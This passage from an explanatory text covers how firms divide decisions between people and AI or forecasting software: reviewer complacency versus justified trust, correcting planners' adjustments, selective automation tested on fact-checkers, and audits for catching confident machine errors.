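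Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval rates better than justified trust does. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers with good grounds for trust would approve more but inspect just as carefully. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers comment largely when they find something to fix. If the agents' code had improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more of it and commented less.

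Yu and colleagues also found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which is evidence against the explanation that the agents generally improved, but people may have learned to give agents more suitable tasks. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably time in a queue, so it doesn't settle why approval rose. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified.

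### Telling trust from neglect

A reviewer's approval rate can rise by the same amount whether the agent has improved or she has stopped paying attention. In this example, she reviews 1,000 plans at the start and another 1,000 later. By the second review, either the agent is better and she is as careful as before, or the agent is the same and she is less careful.

| | At the start | Better agent, same care | Same agent, less care |
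| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound plans | 700 | 900 | 700 |
| Flawed plans | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Sound plans approved | 420 (60%) | 540 (60%) | 455 (65%) |
| Flawed plans approved | 60 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 105 (35%) |
| All plans approved | 480 | 560 | 560 |
| Flawed share of approved plans | 12.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |

Her approval rate rises from 48 to 56 percent whether the agent has improved or she has become careless. But the share of approved plans that are flawed falls in the first case and rises in the second. A firm could find out which has happened by asking a second person, who doesn't know the first decision, to examine a random sample of the approved plans. This is expensive, but a sample of 100 would usually be enough to distinguish a flaw rate of 3.6 percent from one of 18.8 percent.

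Planted errors would test the reviewer's attention more directly, since she should keep catching them however good the agent becomes. To judge interruptions, a firm would need to know whether they came before or after the harmful action, and how many harmful runs nobody interrupted.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest some warning signs that take less effort to check. Reviewers may be losing focus if they spend no longer on complicated plans than on simple ones, or if they stop asking for more information when more is at stake. A drop in review time alone is weaker evidence, because a person who knows an agent well may need less time to find the step that matters. Recording this behavior also lets an employer watch its staff closely. Reviewers who know that a long review looks careful can leave the plan open on the screen while they do something else.

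## Ways to divide the work between planner and machine

A firm can change what it asks its reviewers to do, even if it can't make them more attentive. It can correct their changes before using them, ask them for one piece of information, or send them only some of the cases. These designs differ in how much they leave to the reviewer, and each has a weakness.

### Correcting the planner's number

The design that leaves most to planners lets them change forecasts as they like and then scales their changes. The firm looks at past changes to see how far sales usually moved in the planner's direction:

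corrected forecast = software's forecast + b × (planner's forecast − software's forecast)

Suppose planners' increases have usually been two and a half times as large as they should have been, so b is 0.4. When the tomato planner raises the forecast from 100 to 130, the firm uses 112, which is much closer to the 110 tins that customers want. Petropoulos and colleagues averaged the planner's forecast with the software's after a big loss, which in effect set b at 0.5.

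Fildes and colleagues found that a statistical correction improved the accuracy of the adjusted forecasts in their collection of about 147,000. A firm can also use a different b for each kind of change. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025), which examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies, found that planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and the size of a reduction, but poor at choosing the size of an increase. A firm could therefore accept reductions in full and let the software set the size of each increase. The paper's method, which builds on these findings, was about as accurate as more traditional ones and required much less from planners. In an online experiment, it cut planning time by 38 percent.

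The correction stops working if planners change their behaviour. A planner who notices that the firm cuts her increases to 40 percent of what she enters can enter 175 to get the 130 she wants. New software can also change how people adjust. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and a field study at a multinational retailer, and reports that managers made larger adjustments when an AI system performed poorly. A value of b estimated under the old software could then be badly wrong.

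Scaling also weakens a planner's most valuable changes. If a data error makes the software forecast 10 tins and she enters the correct figure of 100, the firm uses 46.

### Asking only for the missing information

A firm can instead ask planners only how much to correct the algorithm's forecast, as *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends, and use the answer as an input to the algorithm. This works better than asking planners for a forecast because it gives them fewer chances to make random errors.

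Suppose the software correctly estimates ordinary demand at 100 tins, and the planner knows that a fair will add 10. If the firm asks her for a forecast, she also has to estimate ordinary demand. She misreads the sales history as 85 and answers 95. The software can subtract its own 100, but the resulting −5 doesn't show whether she expects the fair to reduce sales or has misread the history. If the firm asks only how much to correct the software's estimate for the fair, she answers 10.

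A consistent mistake would do no harm. If she always read the history 15 tins too low, the software could learn from her past forecasts to add 15, but it can't do this when her error changes from week to week. The paper proves that asking for the correction has no advantage when people are perfectly consistent. The advantage grows with people's random error in reading the data that the algorithm already uses, and shrinks with their random error in judging their private information.

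Asking the planner for a correction instead of a forecast helps less when she misjudges the private information more. Suppose private information typically moves demand by 30 tins up or down, and the planner typically misreads the sales history by 20. If she typically misjudges the private information by 10 tins, the best statistical use of her forecast leaves a typical error of about 18 tins, while the best use of her correction leaves about 9.5. If she typically misjudges it by 30, the errors are about 23 and 21. The gap is smaller because her forecast and her correction both contain the same large misjudgment.

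Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. According to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), the method can improve predictions of how long surgery will take, a case in which the surgeon may know something about the patient that isn't in the hospital's data.

To judge what information an algorithm is missing, people have to know what it already uses, which is why giving them a list of its inputs reduced error in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Asking people for missing information also assumes that the algorithm's own data are correct. If a stock record has an extra zero, a manager who sees the half-empty shelf has no information about demand to add, so she needs a separate way to report the error.

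### Naming the event and leaving its size to the software

A planner may know that a fair is coming but not how many tins it will sell. Walton College's *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting* describes human-guided learning, in which she tells the software only that a special event will take place, and the software estimates its effect. If earlier fairs added an average of 12 tins, her note raises the forecast from 100 to 112. The reasoning is that models are better at finding regular patterns, separating them from noise and judging whether they will last, while people are better at spotting an event that breaks the pattern.

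In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) tested the method in a laboratory experiment and in a field study of over 3 million events at a partner firm. The method was more accurate than four established ones: letting people adjust the forecast, correcting their judgments statistically, averaging their forecast with the model's, and using their judgment as an input to the model.

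It is less clear whether planners should also estimate the strength of the event, as they do in a related method called integrative judgment learning. Brau and colleagues found that this method and human-guided learning performed similarly, though human-guided learning was sometimes more accurate. Describing the same research, Van Hove (2024) instead emphasizes in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* that integrative judgment learning beat other methods in the laboratory and in most field cases. In both accounts, planners contributed more by giving the model information than by changing its forecast.

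Experts' full forecasts can also be useful data, especially for new products. *Predictably Unpredictable?* tested this with data from Canyon Bicycles, where a new bicycle model has no sales history and frequent shortages distort the sales records of older ones. A machine-learning forecast had 24 percent less error than a purely judgmental one. Adding the experts' forecasts reduced the remaining error by 14 percent, for a total reduction of about 35 percent.

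Human-guided learning needs data from similar past events, so it offers little help with a pandemic or a town's first fair. It also depends on planners using the labels carefully. If they mark ten fairs and 40 ordinary weeks as special, and each fair adds 12 tins, the software will estimate that a special week adds only 2.4. Planners who habitually make small, needless changes could therefore spoil the data by labelling too many weeks, even though they no longer adjust the forecast itself.

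### A supervisor who picks one of two numbers

A firm can also have a supervisor choose between the software's forecast and the planner's revision. The supervisor usually knows less about the product than the planner, but can check how often similar revisions have helped.

Suppose planners raise and lower forecasts equally often, and 40 percent of their increases and 70 percent of their reductions have made forecasts more accurate. A supervisor who knows only the overall figure of 55 percent should accept every revision and will be right 55 percent of the time. One who knows both figures should accept reductions and reject increases, and will be right 65 percent of the time. A supervisor who thinks the overall figure means accepting about 55 percent of revisions, without knowing which ones are better, will be right only about half the time.

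In *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) ran two experiments in which they told supervisors how likely a revision to an AI forecast was to help. Supervisors given only an overall probability showed signs of being too optimistic and of anchoring on the average. The researchers then gave separate probabilities by the direction and size of the change. Widening the gap between these probabilities did not significantly change how supervisors used the guidance when the level of detail stayed the same. When the gap was wide, supervisors followed the guidance more often if it was more detailed.

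The probabilities describe groups of revisions, so a supervisor would have to ask the planner to learn that a particular increase is based on a phone call from a customer. If she follows the probabilities without ever asking, a computer rule could do the same work.

### Letting through only promising overrides

Such a rule is a filter that predicts whether each override will help and accepts only those predicted to help, much as Zalando's profit forecasts could separate most of its good discounts from its bad ones. A filter can also spare planners from reviewing cases they are unlikely to improve. In her slides, the operations researcher Imdahl describes a setting in which planners rarely change the system's recommendations but may still have to review every one. Some of their changes also make results worse. She proposes automating the decisions that are already good enough.

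This works only if a firm can tell in advance where people help. Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that this is sometimes possible. In an X-ray task, they identified a group of nearly 30 percent of patients for whom human judgment could improve the algorithm's predictions, even though algorithms often did better than people on average.

A filter trained on ordinary overrides may block an unusual one that is justified. When the extra zero in the stock record leads the software to order no tomatoes, the manager's order for seven cases is a very large increase. Large increases have tended to turn out badly, so a filter that uses only the direction and size of a change would reject it. A firm could exempt overrides that come with new evidence, such as a photograph of the shelf, and check later whether the evidence was real.

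### Choosing which cases a person sees

In all of these designs, the person can contribute to any case. Under selective automation, the machine decides some cases alone and sends the rest to people. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that a machine can be better than people on average without being better on every case. To divide the work well, a firm needs to estimate both the machine's and the person's chance of error on each case.

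Agarwal and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for yes-or-no questions in their fact-checking study. Let x be the machine's probability that the answer is yes, and let V(x) be the share of cases people get right when they see that probability. If x is well calibrated, a machine that picks the likelier answer will be right with a probability equal to the larger of x and 1 − x. The firm should therefore

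automate if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise show x to a person and let them decide

When the machine's figure is 50 percent, fact-checkers are right 62 percent of the time, more often than the machine's guess, so a person should decide. When the figure is 81 percent, the machine would be right 81 percent of the time and people about 79 percent, so the machine should decide. The rule gave people the statements with a figure between 33 and 69 percent.

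People who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the machine, because they could always copy its answer. The fact-checkers fell short of that standard, but a firm doesn't need to know why its own staff fall short. It only has to show them the machine's probabilities for a while, record how often the staff are right at each probability level, and compare their accuracy with the machine's.

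The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or on which other cases the firm has automated. This is less likely to hold when people and the machine share much of their evidence, as the radiologists and their AI did. The method also requires knowing the right answers, which a court can't learn for defendants it detains.

### Five policies tested on fact-checkers

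Agarwal and colleagues used the first round of their experiment to predict how accurate different policies would be, then tested five of them in a second round. About 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each policy. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided alone, which count as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Seconds of a person's time per statement |
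| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides confident cases; people see its figure on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest without its figure | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide every case and see the AI's figure | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide every case and see one of three figures (low, middle, high) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People decide every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

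All five predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest miss was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people.

The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than letting the AI decide every case, so involving people helped. But once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its figure on the rest improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. People learn very little from a figure near 50 percent. The AI and the people could therefore work separately with about the same accuracy, using roughly a third of the human time needed for people to decide every case.

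Having a computer combine people's own probability estimates with the AI's would not have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best statistical combination would be right 75.3 percent of the time, about the same as the best policy they tested. The result at Canyon was different, perhaps because the bicycle experts knew more that was missing from their model than the amateur fact-checkers did.

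### What a better model leaves for people

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and had access to the web. They ran the new model on 5,000 of the statements and assumed that people would respond to each probability as they had in the first round.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
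| People decide everything and see its figure | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of the work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Before rounding, the gain from the best division over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The best division still gives people about one statement in seven, but most of these are near the edge of the range where people do better, so it hardly matters who decides them.

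The second row matters more for a firm that insists on a human decision. Giving people the final say on every statement made the results slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone, but it would make them 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone. A review step that improves accuracy at first can therefore reduce it after the firm upgrades its model, even if the reviewers work as before.

These are estimates, because nobody has tested people with Sol on this task. People might trust a newer model more, which would change V. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key. Sol is therefore probably more accurate than the table shows, which would leave even less for people to add.

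The result doesn't apply directly to demand planning. The fact-checkers' main advantage over GPT-4o was that they could search the web, which Sol can also do. But even a better model can't use information from a customer's phone call unless somebody enters it. How much work is left for a planner depends on how good the model is and how much of her private information the firm has put into the system.

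### Do people and AI do better together?

The fact-checkers are one example of a pattern that Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found in a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

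*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. This is likely because people who are good at a task can also tell when to follow the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that combining the two tended to reduce accuracy in decisions but improve results when people created something, such as text or images.

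That meta-analysis mostly covers older systems. Its experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mainly used simple classifiers, and those from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall loss or gain. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and calculating for the new analysis, and the researchers made only small checks.

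The comparison with the better of the two is slightly unfair, because whichever scored higher in a small experiment may have been partly lucky. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole loss, since it appears in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

The 2026 analysis compared human–AI combinations with the stronger of the two working alone. Combinations did better on this measure when they divided the work, for example by giving people and the AI different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data and found better results when people learned the right answers afterwards and saw explanations of the AI's advice, but these are also correlations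 between studies.

A firm can also divide the work by choosing when the machine gives advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) argue that people may follow a recommendation too readily because departing from it feels risky, for example if it could lead to an audit. They show in a model that withholding some recommendations can improve decisions.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, gave people 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that advice would change people's minds only when they were unsure. People who used it made better decisions than either people alone or the best algorithm alone. This is good evidence that combining people with an algorithm can improve decisions under the right conditions. The paper also cites a review of 53 articles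 that compared people alone, an algorithm alone, and the two together, in which the combination did best in only 16.

Language models have also helped people forecast world events. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an assistant. People given either of two advanced assistants were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a control group given a weaker model that made no numerical predictions. One of the advanced assistants was designed to give poor advice, by being overconfident and ignoring how often such events usually happen, but it still helped, perhaps because discussing a question makes people think harder about it.

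One unusual question strongly affected these results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 percent and the poor one by 29 percent. The comparison shows only that people forecast better with a better assistant. Testing whether the people added anything would require comparing their forecasts with the assistant's own.

### The errors a confident machine makes

Selective automation removes people from the cases where the machine is most confident, so nobody checks the ones it gets wrong. In the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly two-thirds of the remaining errors would be on statements that no person saw, assuming that people get 62 to 69 percent of the statements left to them right. Some of these apparent errors would be faults in the answer key.

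A serious objection to using average accuracy to decide which cases people should check is that a calibrated probability describes past cases, and a new fault can make the machine wrong without lowering its reported confidence. If the tomato software reported a probability, it would put the chance that a store with 400 tins on record needs no delivery at almost 100%. If Allegheny County had automatically closed every low-scoring report, the hotline workers whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied would never have seen some of the children whom the faulty tool had scored too low.

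One reply is that people would not have caught enough of these errors to justify the ones they would add. Of 1,000 statements with an average AI figure of 81 percent, the AI alone would get 810 right, and people who saw its figure would get about 780 right. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* also warns that discretion can bring new inconsistency and bias into decisions. This answers the objection for ordinary errors, but Agarwal and colleagues measured people's accuracy while the AI was working properly, so their results reveal little about what people would do if it broke down.

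A firm can also weigh errors by their cost. Suppose the software gives a plan a 3 percent chance of being wrong, and the firm could send it to the reviewer who flags 60 percent of wrong plans and 5 percent of sound ones. Approving the plan unread is right 97 percent of the time, and the reviewer is right 94 percent of the time, so a rule based on accuracy would skip the review. But if a wrong plan costs $2,000, her review saves an average of $36 and costs about $2.20, including her colleague's time to investigate flags. Even if she caught only half as many errors because they are rare, the review would save much more than it costs. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method works for goals other than accuracy, as long as the firm can measure the results.

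When reviewing every confident case would cost too much, a firm can send a random sample to people who don't see the machine's answer. If the machine is right about 98 percent of these cases, a sample of 200 should contain about four errors. If a fault has raised the error rate to 10 percent, the sample should contain about 20, and the firm will know something is wrong. The sample also shows whether the probabilities used to decide who handles each case are still accurate.

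Sampling works for faults that affect many cases, but it would almost certainly miss one extra zero among millions of stock records. An automatic check could catch that error by flagging any stock figure that jumps tenfold overnight, but only if somebody has thought to set it up beforehand. An employee who walks past a half-empty shelf can see the problem without knowing anything about the forecast, so a firm that automates its orders should give shop staff an easy way to report it.
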